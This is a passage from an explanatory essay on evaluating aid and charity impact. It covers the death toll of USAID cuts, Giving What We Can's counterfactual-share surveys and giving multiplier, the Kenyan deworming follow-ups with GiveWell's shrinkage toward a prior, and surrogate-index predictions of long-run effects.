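Other governments and funders replaced some of the lost aid. South Africa paid to keep much of its HIV treatment going. Nigeria's lawmakers approved an extra $200 million for health, while American health aid fell by perhaps $500 million. *The many tragedies of ending US aid* (Harford, 2025) describes how private donors took over some programmes through an initiative called PRO (initially the Lifeboat Project). This replacement funding makes the observed toll smaller than the gross forecasts, so a low toll doesn't show that the aid was useless.

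Other donors were cutting aid at the same time. CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* cites projections that by 2026 US aid will be 56% below its 2023 level, British aid 39% below and German aid 36% below. Some deaths that follow the closure of USAID will therefore result from British and German cuts. These cuts also left less money to replace what USAID had paid for.

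Under pressure from Congress, officials also reversed parts of the closure, reopening some cancelled awards and paying for other work through new ones. The Lancet forecast assumed an 83% cut followed by no funding at all. That never happened, so the forecast's failure in 2025 is only weak evidence against the underlying model. The think tank's forecast is easier to test, because anyone can put the actual cut into the formula. The think tank did this in its December update, and the resulting toll still now looks too high.

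A sudden closure is also a poor guide to a world where the agency never existed, and can make its impact look too large or too small. Suppose an agency treats 100,000 HIV patients in one country. If it had never existed, the government would be treating 60,000 of them in its own clinics, so the agency's impact is 40,000 patients. When the agency closes without warning, 70,000 patients lose their treatment for three months. The government then takes over the agency's clinics, staff and records, and within a year it is treating 95,000. An evaluator who measured the agency's impact by counting the patients left untreated would get 70,000 two months after the closure and 5,000 after a year.

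Both kinds of error seem likely for USAID. The first year includes harm that came only from the sudden freeze, which a planned withdrawal could have avoided. Officials promised waivers for life-saving work, but the Center for Global Development found that the waivers brought only limited relief, because few staff remained to run the system and those who did had little guidance. The first year also leaves out harm that the agency's past work helped to postpone. Health workers continued for a time without pay, clinics used up their stocks of medicine, and families sold belongings to buy food. Children who missed a vaccine in 2025 may not be exposed to the disease for years.

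Even a large death toll would be hard to see in global statistics. An estimated 60 million people die worldwide each year, give or take about a million, so 780,000 extra deaths would not stand out. They would be easier to detect in the poorest countries, but those countries have the worst records, and the cuts have made the records worse. Madison365's *One year on from dismantling of USAID* reports that clinics that compiled death figures have closed.

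A better test would compare places according to how much they depended on American money. The Bulwark's *Yes, the Cuts to USAID Have Killed* puts the US share of spending on AIDS at 89% in the DRC and 50–60% in Côte d'Ivoire. If deaths followed similar trends across such places before 2025, then rose most where dependence was greatest, the cuts would be the likely cause. War would still complicate the comparison, because USAID's spending fell sharply in countries with conflicts, by 57% in Yemen and 42% in the DRC. Such work also depends on interviews with vulnerable families. Bauer, who directs food security analysis at the World Food Programme, warns that these could collapse unless donors step in to pay for them.

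## Asking people what they would have done otherwise

Giving What We Can persuades people to donate to other charities, so its impact depends on what those people would have given without it. The same is true of evaluators that recommend charities and advisers who help rich families choose them. Such organisations often report "money moved", the total that people donate through their websites or on their advice. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, says that an adviser "just happened to be in the room" if the donor would have given as much to an equally good charity anyway.

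It is hard to find a comparison group for these donors. A reader of an earlier evaluation suggested using the general population's giving as a benchmark. Giving What We Can replied that its pledgers presumably do give more than other people, but that this could mean either that the pledge made them more generous or that generous people take it. Most organisations therefore ask donors directly. A typical question is how much the donor would have given to effective charities if they had never come across the organisation. The answers give the counterfactual share:

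Counterfactual share = (total given − total that donors say they would have given anyway) ÷ total given

Suppose one donor gave $10,000 and would otherwise have given $4,000, while another gave $90,000 and would otherwise have given $81,000. The organisation caused $15,000 of the $100,000, or 15%. An evaluator who averaged the two donors' percentages, 60% and 10%, would report 35%.

The wording of the question varies. In one of Giving What We Can's surveys, pledgers chose from ranges for the percentage of their donations they would have made if they had never encountered the organisation. In another, they checked the organisation's record of their giving and then entered their best guess at the amount they would have given otherwise. Whitfield (2025), in *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations v0.1*, suggests that smaller organisations add a question at the online checkout.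 Whitfield also recommends using neutral wording, putting the most important question first, and running several short surveys with different wordings instead of one large survey.

These questions also set a baseline, perhaps without the donor noticing, in which the organisation still exists but the donor never encountered it. A pledger who imagines never having encountered Giving What We Can may still imagine a friend telling them about bed nets, even if the friend learned about them from Giving What We Can. The answers can therefore miss influence that spreads between donors.

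### Giving What We Can's counterfactual share

For its 2023–2024 evaluation, Giving What We Can had three estimates for ordinary pledgers. The two surveys described above gave 40.2% and 37.6%, and evidence from the previous evaluation gave 26.0%. Whitfield weighted them according to how reliable they seemed:

0.55 × 40.2% + 0.30 × 37.6% + 0.15 × 26.0% = 37.3%

The largest donors got their own survey. Giving What We Can contacted 29 of them and 14 completed it. Two respondents gave more than $1 million a year on average, and both said that the organisation had made no difference to their giving. Whitfield therefore left out all four pledgers who gave that much. The share for the other large donors was 13.7%. They account for about 19.3% of the remaining donations, which gives the overall figure for pledgers:

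0.807 × 37.3% + 0.193 × 13.7% = 32.7%

Ordinary pledgers show the same pattern. In one survey, the share was 68% among respondents who gave about $3,200 a year and 41% among those who gave about $120,000. An organisation that applies its typical donor's answer to all its money will therefore probably overstate its impact.

Giving What We Can also handles donations from people who have not pledged, and credits itself with 28% of those donations. It surveyed nine of the largest such donors. Five replied, and only one said that the organisation had increased their giving, by about $4,000, which is 0.3% of what the five gave. Whitfield then excluded every non-pledge donor who had given $140,000 or more in a year, which removed about $20 million, or 45% of all non-pledge donations. This is a large adjustment to base on five replies, but it is a cautious one.

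### Donors who don't reply

Many donors ignore surveys, and those who ignore them probably differ from those who reply. In one of the surveys, about 70% of pledgers who had recorded more than $25,000 in donations answered the first question, compared with 10% of those who had recorded nothing. Whitfield assumes that Giving What We Can influenced non-respondents half as much as respondents, or a quarter as much in the conservative estimate. Let s be the share among respondents, r the fraction of the sample's donations that came from respondents, and k the organisation's influence on non-respondents relative to respondents. The adjusted share is:

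s × [r + k(1 − r)]

For the smallest donors, s was 68% and r was 26%. The adjusted share is 43% with k at one half and 30% with k at one quarter. It ranges from 18%, if the organisation had no influence on non-respondents, to 68%, if non-respondents were just like respondents. The range is narrower for the largest ordinary pledgers, from 25% to 41%, because more of their money came from people who replied.

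Whitfield admits having no strong reason for choosing one half and one quarter. The choice moderately affects the overall result, since the conservative assumption lowers the share for pledgers from 32.7% to 26.0%. But even the conservative figure relies on respondents' own judgement of how much the organisation influenced them. If they overestimate this, the true share could be lower than 26%.

### What a pledge is worth

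The 10% Pledge lasts until retirement. To estimate how much a pledge brings in, Whitfield looked at how many pledgers record donations each year. About 59% do so in the first year, but the share then falls quickly and levels off at about 28%. Those who record donations give about $8,500 a year. Over the 35 years from a typical starting age of 30 to retirement at 65, the average pledger records donations in about 10.4 years, for a total of $88,199.

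Four adjustments turn this total into the amount that Giving What We Can causes:

| Step | Best guess | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded lifetime donations | $88,199 | $88,199 |
| Add donations missing from the records (14%; none) | $100,600 | $88,199 |
| Discount later donations (3.5% a year; 5%) | $60,960 | $44,672 |
| Keep only those to highly effective charities (77%; 50%) | $47,192 | $22,425 |
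| Keep only those the organisation caused (33%; 26%) | $15,446 | $5,824 |

The 14% comes from surveys that asked pledgers to correct their records. A few people who had recorded little or nothing reported large gifts, which strongly affects this figure. The time discount reflects the view that a charity can do more with money now than with the same amount later. For effectiveness, the best guess includes donations to charities that Giving What We Can or another impact-focused evaluator supports, while the conservative estimate includes only donations to charities that Giving What We Can itself recommended.

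The first step may be the least certain, because Whitfield had about ten years of data on how pledgers' recording of donations changes, so most of the 35 years is extrapolated. Some pledgers may also keep giving after they stop recording, though when Giving What We Can followed up a small sample of people with no recorded donations, it found little sign that most of them were giving.

### The giving multiplier

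The giving multiplier is the number of dollars an organisation causes to reach effective charities for each dollar it spends. Giving What We Can also subtracts the good its staff could have done elsewhere:

Giving multiplier = (donations caused − value of staff's alternative work) ÷ spending

With amounts in millions of dollars, the best guess for 2023–2024 is (27.5 − 3.9) ÷ 3.9 = 6.0. Of the $27.5 million, $7.0 million came from people who had not pledged and $20.4 million from pledgers. The figure for pledgers averages two estimates. The first, $21.6 million, is mostly future donations by people who pledged in 2023 and 2024. The second, $19.3 million, covers donations made in those two years by everyone with a pledge. Adding the two estimates would eventually count each pledge twice.

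Whitfield assumes that staff could earn twice as much elsewhere and would give half of it to effective charities. Their forgone donations would then equal their current pay. For simplicity, Whitfield also treats all of the organisation's spending as pay, which makes the forgone donations $3.9 million. Several outsiders have told Giving What We Can that the first assumption overstates what its staff could earn. But the calculation also leaves out any good that staff would do through their work elsewhere, and some might have taken jobs at other effective charities.

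Together, the conservative assumptions give a multiplier of (11.6 − 7.9) ÷ 3.9, or about 0.9, so donors would have done slightly better to give directly to the charities. One of these assumptions is that staff could earn four times as much elsewhere. Changing this back to twice as much, while keeping the other conservative assumptions, raises the multiplier to 1.9. Whitfield thinks it very unlikely that all the conservative assumptions are right at once, which seems reasonable.

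In Flynn-Do's report on giving multipliers, Founders Pledge counts staff time as a cost rather than subtracting it from the donations caused. Applied to Giving What We Can's best guesses, this method gives 27.5 ÷ (3.9 + 3.9) = 3.5 instead of 6.0. Both methods give a multiplier above 1 exactly when the donations caused exceed spending and staff time combined, but they can rank organisations differently. An organisation that spends $1 million, causes $11 million in donations and uses staff time worth $2 million would score 9 by Giving What We Can's method and 3.7 by Founders Pledge's. Another that spends $1 million, causes $8 million in donations and employs people who would otherwise have donated nothing would score 8 by both.

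Whitfield accepts that counting staff time as a cost may make sense for a community deciding how to use all its money and labour. Giving What We Can's method is better suited to a donor who has only money to allocate.

### From 30 to 6, and an outside estimate

Giving What We Can's previous evaluation put the multiplier for 2020–2022 at 30. Two real changes explain much of the fall since then. Annual spending rose from about $760,000 to $2.0 million, partly because of the one-off cost of becoming independent from its parent organisation. The number of new 10% Pledges also fell, from about 1,200 a year to 700. If spending had stayed at its old level, the multiplier would have been about 17.

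The rest of the fall comes from better measurement. The earlier evaluation found that average donations per pledger held steady over the years, while the new one found that they declined. This was the main reason the estimated value of a pledge fell from $24,000 to $15,000. The new evaluation was also stricter about large non-pledge donors. Whitfield thinks some of these corrections apply to the earlier period too, so the old figure of 30 was probably too high.

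Giving What We Can's *Understanding and improving our impact is core to our work* reports that the organisation caused $16 million in donations in 2025 at a cost of $2.3 million, a multiplier of about 7. This is similar to the multiplier for 2023–2024.

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), an outside organisation, forecast that each additional dollar Giving What We Can spent on promoting pledges in 2025 would raise about $13 for GiveWell's top charities. This is a marginal figure, whereas the 7 is an average. Giving What We Can expects its marginal multiplier to be lower than its average, so the estimates conflict unless promoting pledges is much more productive than the rest of its work. CEARCH's figure is also sensitive to how much future donations are discounted. When a reader applied a discount rate of about 10% a year to an updated version of the estimate, it fell from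 14 to 8.

CEARCH combined Giving What We Can's surveys with outside studies of how people report their giving. Whitfield reports that Giving What We Can assumed in its 2020–2022 evaluation that pledgers gave 127% of what they recorded and that the organisation caused 30% of it, while CEARCH assumed 78% and 50%. Multiplying each pair gives 38% and 39% of recorded donations. These results are close because the large differences between the inputs nearly cancel out. CEARCH then made a further allowance for pledgers who give without reporting it, so the two estimates are further apart than these figures suggest.

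### Comparing organisations

In August 2026 Rethink Priorities announced a report by the economist Samara Mendez on whether donors can use counterfactual shares to choose between fundraising organisations. Mendez collected estimates covering 2022 to 2026, which 22 organisations in more than ten countries had shared voluntarily, and recalculated them all on a common basis. Among organisations with roughly similar surveys, about 60% of the apparent difference in estimates came from their methods rather than their donors.

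Giving What We Can's formula for non-respondents shows how this can happen. Suppose two organisations have identical donors who give identical answers. In both, respondents account for 40% of the money, and the share among them is 60%. An organisation that assumes non-respondents are just like respondents will report 60%. One that assumes non-respondents were influenced only a quarter as much will report 33%. A funder who saw only these two results could easily conclude that the first organisation was nearly twice as good at finding new money.

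Mendez's report recommends standard questions for donors and a standard way to weight their answers. It also disputes the widespread belief that effective altruists would have donated just as much without these organisations. If Mendez is right, organisations that heavily discount such donors underestimate their own impact.

Even with a standard survey, organisations would still differ in what they count as additional. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Influenced Giving Reports* estimate that between January 2019 and March 2025 the organisation influenced at least $59 million in donations to the charities it recommended, and that $28 million of this (47%) would not otherwise have gone to those charities. The organisation also gave out $6.3 million in grants, and estimates that $3.8 million of this (60%) would not otherwise have reached the neglected countries, groups and kinds of work it funded.

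The 47% can't be compared directly with Giving What We Can's 33%, because the two figures measure different things. In the 47%, a switch to a recommended charity counts in full even if the donor would otherwise have given to another good animal charity. An organisation with a short list of recommendations will record more of these switches than one that accepts a wide range of charities. If the $28 million would otherwise have gone to charities half as good, the gain is equivalent to giving the recommended ones only $14 million.

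Whitfield's toolkit advises organisations without their own survey to borrow a figure from a similar organisation, such as the 32% that Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform, used for 2019–2022. This is sensible for a small group that can't afford a survey. But if several organisations borrow from each other and report similar shares, the similarity is not independent evidence that the figure is right.

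### How far to trust the answers

A donor who took the pledge ten years ago has to imagine how the past decade would have gone without it. They might have read about effective charities elsewhere, or they might have bought a bigger house and never thought about such charities. Few people can know which. Whitfield calls this a difficult judgement and suggests comparing the answers with outside benchmarks in future. The two main surveys used different formats but produced similar figures, 40.2% and 37.6%. This is mildly reassuring about the format, but both surveys relied on donors imagining what they would have done, so they could share the same error.

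The wish to make a good impression could bias the answers in either direction. A donor grateful to Giving What We Can may exaggerate its influence. In the exchange about the earlier evaluation, a reader argued that donors care more about looking generous, which would lead them to exaggerate what they would have given anyway. Suppose a donor gave $10,000 and would have given $2,000 without the organisation, but says $5,000. The measured share of the donation due to the organisation falls from 80% to 50%. The reader's argument is plausible, but the survey data can't show which motive is stronger. CEARCH adds that the design of Giving What We Can's surveys left room for two other known problems. People tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, and the order of the options affects which one they pick.

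Surveys about donation amounts can also miss other kinds of influence. Among non-pledge donors who said Giving What We Can had not changed how much they gave in 2024, 40% said it had influenced their first donation to a highly effective charity. Some of them might never have started giving to such charities without it, yet the calculation counts their donations as unaffected.

Small samples are another source of error, because donations are so unequal that a few large donors can change the average a lot. Whitfield suspects that this is the main reason the earlier surveys gave a lower share than the new ones.

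Finally, most of these organisations evaluate themselves, choosing the questions, the weights and the assumptions about non-respondents. Giving What We Can doesn't seem to have abused this freedom. It published a figure a fifth the size of its previous one, and CEARCH, the outside evaluator, produced a higher estimate. However, CEARCH relied partly on the same surveys, so it could not fully correct for donors who misjudge what they would have done otherwise. An organisation with a weaker research team or a greater need for money could produce a flattering estimate without saying anything false.

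### Checking the answers with an experiment

A randomised trial could show how accurate donors' answers are. Suppose an organisation has a mailing list of 20,000 people who have not pledged, and it invites a random half to pledge. Over the next year, the invited half give an average of $120 each to effective charities, and the other half give $100. The invitation therefore caused $20 × 10,000 = $200,000 in donations.

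The organisation then surveys the people who accepted. They gave $500,000 in total and say they would have given $200,000 without the invitation. The survey estimate of the invitation's effect is therefore $300,000, which is 50% more than the trial estimate. For similar donors in future, the organisation could multiply the survey estimate by two-thirds.

A single large donor can distort such a trial. If someone who gives $300,000 a year happens to be in the invited half, they raise its average by $30, which is more than the whole effect. The organisation would probably have to leave out its largest donors, so the trial would miss much of the money. It would also have to find out what people gave elsewhere, which may mean another survey. Everyone on the list already knows the organisation, so the trial measures the effect of an invitation rather than the effect of the organisation's existence.

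Cheaper checks can address particular weaknesses. An organisation can randomly assign two wordings of a question to see how much the wording changes the answers. It can ask new donors what they gave in the year before they joined, which is easier to answer than a hypothetical question, although their giving might have grown anyway. It can follow up with a random sample of non-respondents until most reply, and use their answers in place of an assumed one half. Whitfield hopes to predict what new groups of pledgers will donate and compare the predictions with what they give. That would test the $100,000 estimate of lifetime donations, but not the estimate that Giving What We Can causes about a third of them.

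## Long-run effects that can be followed or predicted

Giving What We Can had about ten years of data on its pledgers and had to assume what they would do in the other 25. Most evaluators have less data. Following people for decades is expensive, funders want answers sooner, and the comparison group often receives the programme once a trial ends. *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) cites a review that found few studies of development programmes with more than seven years of follow-up.

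### How long an effect lasts

Suppose a programme raises a family's income by $100 in its first year. The total gain depends on what happens afterwards:

| Assumption | First 3 years | 40 years | 40 years, discounted at 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant for 40 years | $300 | $4,000 | $2,058 |
| Shrinks by a tenth each year | $271 | $985 | $741 |
| Constant for seven years, then gone | $300 | $700 | $624 |

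An evaluator who stopped after three years could hardly tell these cases apart, yet the largest total is almost six times the smallest. Discounting reduces that ratio to a little over three.

Cash transfers are one of the few programmes with enough studies to estimate how quickly their effects fade. The Happier Lives Institute combined 38 studies of cash given to poor people in low- and middle-income countries. On average, recipients' wellbeing was 0.10 standard deviations higher about two years after the transfers began, or roughly a quarter of a point on a 0 to 10 scale. The effect appeared to shrink at a constant rate and reach zero after about seven years.

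If the effect is 0.10 standard deviations at two years and falls in a straight line to zero at seven, it starts at 0.14 and adds up to 0.14 × 7 ÷ 2 = 0.49 standard deviations times years. If it had instead stayed at 0.10 for 40 years, the total would be 4, about eight times as much. For a transfer of $1,000, the institute estimates a total of 0.38, or roughly 0.87 WELLBYs. But seven years is a reasonable guess, because only one of the 38 studies followed people for more than five years, and the institute found no statistically significant decay in the effects of either lump sums or regular payments when it analysed them separately.

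### A deworming trial followed for twenty years

The best-known long follow-up is of a deworming trial that began in 1998 in Busia, a farming district in western Kenya where more than 90% of children had intestinal worms. A charity offered deworming pills in 75 schools with over 32,000 pupils. The researchers listed the schools by area and size and put every third one in the same group, making three groups of 25. The first group started treatment in 1998, the second in 1999 and the third in 2001. The first two groups are treated as the treatment group and the third as the control group. Pupils in the treatment group were due 2.4 more years of deworming on average than those in the control group, so the trial compares more deworming with less, rather than with none.

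Over the first two years, absence from the treatment schools fell by a quarter. Infections also fell among untreated pupils, including those at nearby schools, because fewer worms were spreading. *The Contribution of Community Health Education to Sustainable Control* recounts that the researchers found no evidence of better test scores. After ten years, Baird, Hicks and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Worms at Work* that deworming had earned an annual return of 32%, but many of the participants were still in school at that point.

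Hamory and colleagues used interviews from 10, 15 and 20 years after the programme began. Interviewers searched across Kenya and abroad for a sample of about 7,500 former pupils, and in the last round they surveyed 84% of those still alive. The table gives the estimated effect of the extra deworming on yearly consumption per household member and on the participant's own earnings, in dollars adjusted for local prices.

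| Group | Consumption | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +$305 (14%) | +$80 (7%) |
| Men | +$513 (20%) | +$118 (7%) |
| Women | +$89 (5%) | +$41 (6%) |
| Over 12 in 1998 | +$886 (46%) | +$258 (22%) |
| 12 or younger in 1998 | −$179 (−8%) | −$75 (−6%) |

These estimates are very imprecise. The standard error of the $305 is $159, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to about $620. The p-value is 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and for earnings it is 0.30. Only the gains among older pupils are clearly significant, and they are hard to explain. Older pupils gained more schooling from deworming than younger ones, which might explain their larger gains, but women gained more schooling than men and less income. Before analysing the 20-year data, the researchers had predicted that the difference between age groups would be minimal by then.

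The programme could be worth its cost even if its effect is much smaller than estimated. The pills cost less than $1 per child per year. Hamory and colleagues calculate that, including the cost of extra teachers, a gain of $7.99 a year between the tenth and twenty-fifth years would be enough for a 10% annual return. Taken at face value, their estimates imply returns of 37% based on consumption and 41% based on earnings.

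### The participants' children

The same team then asked whether deworming had helped the next generation. *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming* (Walker, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that 59 of every 1,000 children born to the treatment group died before age five, compared with 76 in the control group. Treated mothers had more schooling and were more likely to give birth in a clinic or hospital. Treated fathers had more money and were more likely to live in a city. Any of these differences could have helped the children survive, but the study can't separate their effects.

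The *Supplemental Appendix* (Walker, Asman and colleagues, 2026) to the journal version still reports a reduction of 17 deaths per 1,000, with a standard error of 7. The estimate stays between 14 and 21 when the researchers change the weights, the control variables or the sample. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Lane writes that two outside evaluators generally found the paper credible, and adds that a benefit of this size could affect how deworming compares with bed nets.

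Duhon, Fernald and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational Human Capital Impacts and Complementarities in Kenya*, studied 3,500 children aged three to eight. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Assessing the Intergenerational Impacts of Deworming on Child Health & Development*, dewormed parents reported that their children were healthier and had better social and emotional skills. The older children also scored higher on cognitive tests, except for those most affected by Covid school closures.

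These results all come from one division of 75 schools, so they are less independent than they look. If the 25 control schools happened to be in places with slightly worse prospects, every follow-up would have the same error.

### The worm wars

In 2015 two re-analyses of the original data set off a public argument known as the "worm wars". It was partly about how much the programme had improved attendance at neighbouring schools. Hicks, Kremer and Miguel (2015), who worked on the follow-ups, replied in *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* that mass deworming was still a cost-effective investment where worms are widespread.

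The argument also covered other trials. Reviews by the Cochrane Collaboration, which summarises medical evidence, had found no average benefit from treating whole populations, while a rival review found that children gained weight. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the estimates have since converged. Cochrane's latest estimate is a gain of 0.11 kg (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.24), and the rival review's is 0.13 kg (0.03 to 0.24). The two sides now disagree mainly about whether the average gain could be zero.

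Both sides accept that children with confirmed infections benefit a lot. Mass treatment also reaches uninfected children, which lowers the average benefit. If a pill adds 0.5 kg to an infected child's weight and nothing to anyone else's, the average gain is 0.45 kg where 90% of children have worms and 0.1 kg where 20% do. Results from Busia, where heavy flooding had probably made infections worse, are therefore likely to overstate the benefit in most other places.

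### Shrinking a noisy estimate

A gain of 14% in adult consumption is a lot to expect from a few years of cheap pills that add about a tenth of a kilogram to a child's weight. An evaluator can account for that doubt by combining the study's result with a prior, a judgement of how large the effect was likely to be before anyone saw the result.

Let θ be the true effect. The prior is that θ is around m, with standard deviation s. The study reports x, with standard error e. If both the prior and the study's error follow normal distributions, the probability of each possible θ, given the result, is proportional to:

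exp(−(θ − m)² ÷ 2s²) × exp(−(x − θ)² ÷ 2e²)

The first term favours values near the prior and the second favours values near the result. Their product is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak, where (θ − m) ÷ s² = (x − θ) ÷ e². Solving for θ gives a weighted average of the result and the prior:

Best estimate = w × x + (1 − w) × m, where w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Suppose the prior has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 2 points, and a study's result is 10%. If the result's standard error is 2 points, w is 0.5 and the best estimate is 5.5%. If the standard error is 6 points, w is 0.1 and the best estimate is 1.9%, because noisier results shrink further towards the prior.

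GiveWell makes a large adjustment of this kind. In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, Alex Cohen of GiveWell reports that the Kenyan surveys together suggest an effect on income and consumption of 0.109 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 11%. GiveWell's prior was about 1%, and its best guess after seeing the results is about 1.4%, which is 13% of the measured effect.

GiveWell reached this figure through several informal calculations rather than the formula alone, but the formula shows how strong a prior the figure implies. A result of 10.9% raised the best guess from 1% to only 1.4%, so w is about 0.04. If the standard error is 7 points, close to that of the consumption estimate, the prior's standard deviation is about 1.4 points, and GiveWell would have thought an effect above 4% very unlikely. Doubling that standard deviation raises the best guess to 2.4%. Because the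 trial has little influence on the answer, anyone who thinks GiveWell is too sceptical would need to challenge its prior.

Even after the discount, the case for deworming may hold. 13% of the $80 earnings gain is about $10 a year, which is above the $7.99 needed for a 10% return.

Cohen also writes that GiveWell used to assume that the effect stays constant over a 40-year working life. The surveys taken separately suggest a decline, from 0.23 after ten years to 0.19 after 15 and 0.07 after 20. After criticism from the Happier Lives Institute, GiveWell gave a 50% weight to the possibility that this decline is real rather than the result of chance and changes in the survey questions. Ten other studies of childhood programmes gave little guidance, since three suggested declining effects, two suggested growing ones and five were mixed.

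This change reduced the estimated benefit by only 10%, mainly because GiveWell shrinks each survey's result separately towards a prior that it assumes is constant. This turns 0.23, 0.19 and 0.07 into 1.6%, 1.5% and 1.3%, which are all close to the prior, so most of the decline disappears.

### The optimizer's curse

Shrinkage matters even more when choosing the best of many organisations. The one with the highest estimate is probably better than average, but its estimate is probably also too high. Decision analysts call the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse. It happens even if each estimate is unbiased on its own.

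Suppose ten charities have true values that vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and an evaluator measures each with a standard error of 4. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top estimate will average 10 + 1.54 × 5 = 17.7. The weight on the estimate is w = 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36, so that charity's true value will average only 10 + 0.36 × 7.7 = 12.8. Donors should still choose it, but they should expect about 5 units less than its estimate.

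Shrinkage can also change the ranking of charities if some estimates are noisier than others. One charity's estimate of 20, with a standard error of 6, shrinks to 12. Another's estimate of 16, with a standard error of 3, shrinks to 13, so the second charity should rank first.

The same problem can arise without a formal ranking. Researchers, donors and journalists pay more attention to a trial with a striking and welcome result than to one that found nothing. Deworming might never have become so prominent if the first results from Busia had been unremarkable, which is a further reason to be cautious about the size of the effect.

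In 2022 GiveWell removed deworming from its list of top charities. According to Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, GiveWell was more uncertain about deworming than about the charities it kept, and it wanted a high likelihood of significant impact rather than a small chance of an enormous one. It continued to make grants for deworming. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) estimates that its past grants for deworming in India were about ten times as cost-effective as its benchmark. GiveWell has since become less confident about the programme in Kenya, and plans to support it until 2027 while the charity running it prepares to leave. GiveWell's main worry is that infections will rebound.

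### Predicting from early results

If the true effect of deworming is near 1.4%, further interviews are unlikely to confirm it. Detecting an effect that small would require a standard error of about 0.7 points instead of 7. Because the standard error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the sample size, the trial would need about a hundred times as many schools, or 7,500. Evaluators therefore often have to predict long-run effects from outcomes they can measure early, known as surrogates.

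Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction. Take a trial of smaller classes that has recorded test scores but can't wait for the pupils to grow up. The researcher finds a second set of data on people whose test scores and adult earnings are both known, and uses it to work out how earnings vary with scores. The researcher then predicts earnings for every pupil in the trial and compares the average prediction in small and large classes. In the simplest case:

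Predicted long-run effect = Σ (effect on each surrogate × change in the long-run outcome per unit of that surrogate)

If small classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, and each maths point goes with $100 of extra yearly earnings and each reading point with $50, the predicted gain is $500 a year.

The method needs a fair comparison in the trial, which random assignment provides. It also needs the link between surrogates and the long-run outcome to be the same in both datasets, which the researchers call comparability. The most contested assumption is surrogacy, which means that among people with the same surrogates and background, treatment must be unrelated to the long-run outcome. This fails if, for instance, small classes also teach patience, which raises earnings without affecting test scores.

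A prediction can be wrong even if the whole effect passes through the surrogates. Conscientious pupils tend to score well and earn more later, but coaching a pupil to a higher score doesn't make them conscientious. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that ignoring such hidden traits makes predictions too high. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a programme improves the surrogate but harms the long-run outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method for data with such hidden traits.

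Deworming shows how much a prediction can depend on the choice of surrogates. Hamory and colleagues estimate that pupils attended school for an extra 0.15 years on average. Assuming a year of school raises earnings by 10%, the extra schooling alone would raise them by 1.5%. This is close to GiveWell's best guess and far below the measured gain in consumption. Either deworming helped in other ways, such as through better health, or the measured gain is too high.

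### The test in California

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people had been randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the following nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

The researchers set aside the nine-year results for Riverside and tried to predict them from its early employment, earnings and welfare records. They estimated how early outcomes relate to later ones using 13,725 people in three other Californian locations, without using information on who had been in the programme there. The table compares the index with the simpler method of assuming that the average effect so far will continue.

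| Quarters of data used | Surrogate index | Average effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| 24 | 6.4 | 8.5 |

With a year and a half of data, the index's estimate was almost exactly right, while the simpler method's estimate was nearly twice the true effect because the programme's early gains faded. The index did about as well on earnings, where it predicted $239 a quarter and the actual figure was $249.

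This is impressive, but the researchers knew that six quarters were enough only because they had all nine years of data. An estimate based on three quarters would have been a third too low. With six quarters of data, surrogacy passed a statistical test but comparability failed one, so the accuracy may have been partly luck. Without assuming surrogacy, the same data are consistent with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have predicted the results of several programmes. That seems the right approach, since one success in California is weak evidence that an index would work for job training in Kenya.

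### How well predictions have done

Online companies have the most experience with such predictions, because they run thousands of experiments a year and care about effects that appear after most of those experiments end. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of data from Netflix experiments to predict effects after 63 days. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the measured effects about 95% of the time. However, when most changes make little difference, two methods can agree often because neither finds an effect. Among changes that had a clear benefit after 63 days, the predictions identified only 79% in one comparison and 65% in another.

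Predictions over longer periods can also work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, with more than a month of data, estimates from an index were indistinguishable from the measured effect on 18-month revenue.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They largely agreed that effects seldom change direction over time. One exception was at Facebook, where people who were sent fewer notifications spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. Changes in size are much more common. A new badge at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but only 2.5% later. At the music service Pandora, some effects of extra advertising more than doubled between two months and a year.

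The experts also thought that elaborate indices seldom do much better than the early effect on the outcome of interest. That simple method did badly in the Californian test, but the apparent conflict comes mostly from different standards of success. The simple method got the direction of the effect right in California, which may be enough for a company deciding whether to launch a feature. A donor comparing charities also needs to know the size of the effect, and a prediction of twice the true effect could easily lead the donor to fund the wrong charity.

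Sigerson and colleagues warn that a surrogate can stop predicting the long-run outcome once people aim for it. If users who return after seven days tend to stay, a company could send everyone a reminder on the seventh day, and the returns would no longer predict much. A charity whose funders reward school attendance could fill classrooms without teaching anyone more. Sigerson and colleagues therefore recommend running at least a few long experiments to check the predictions.

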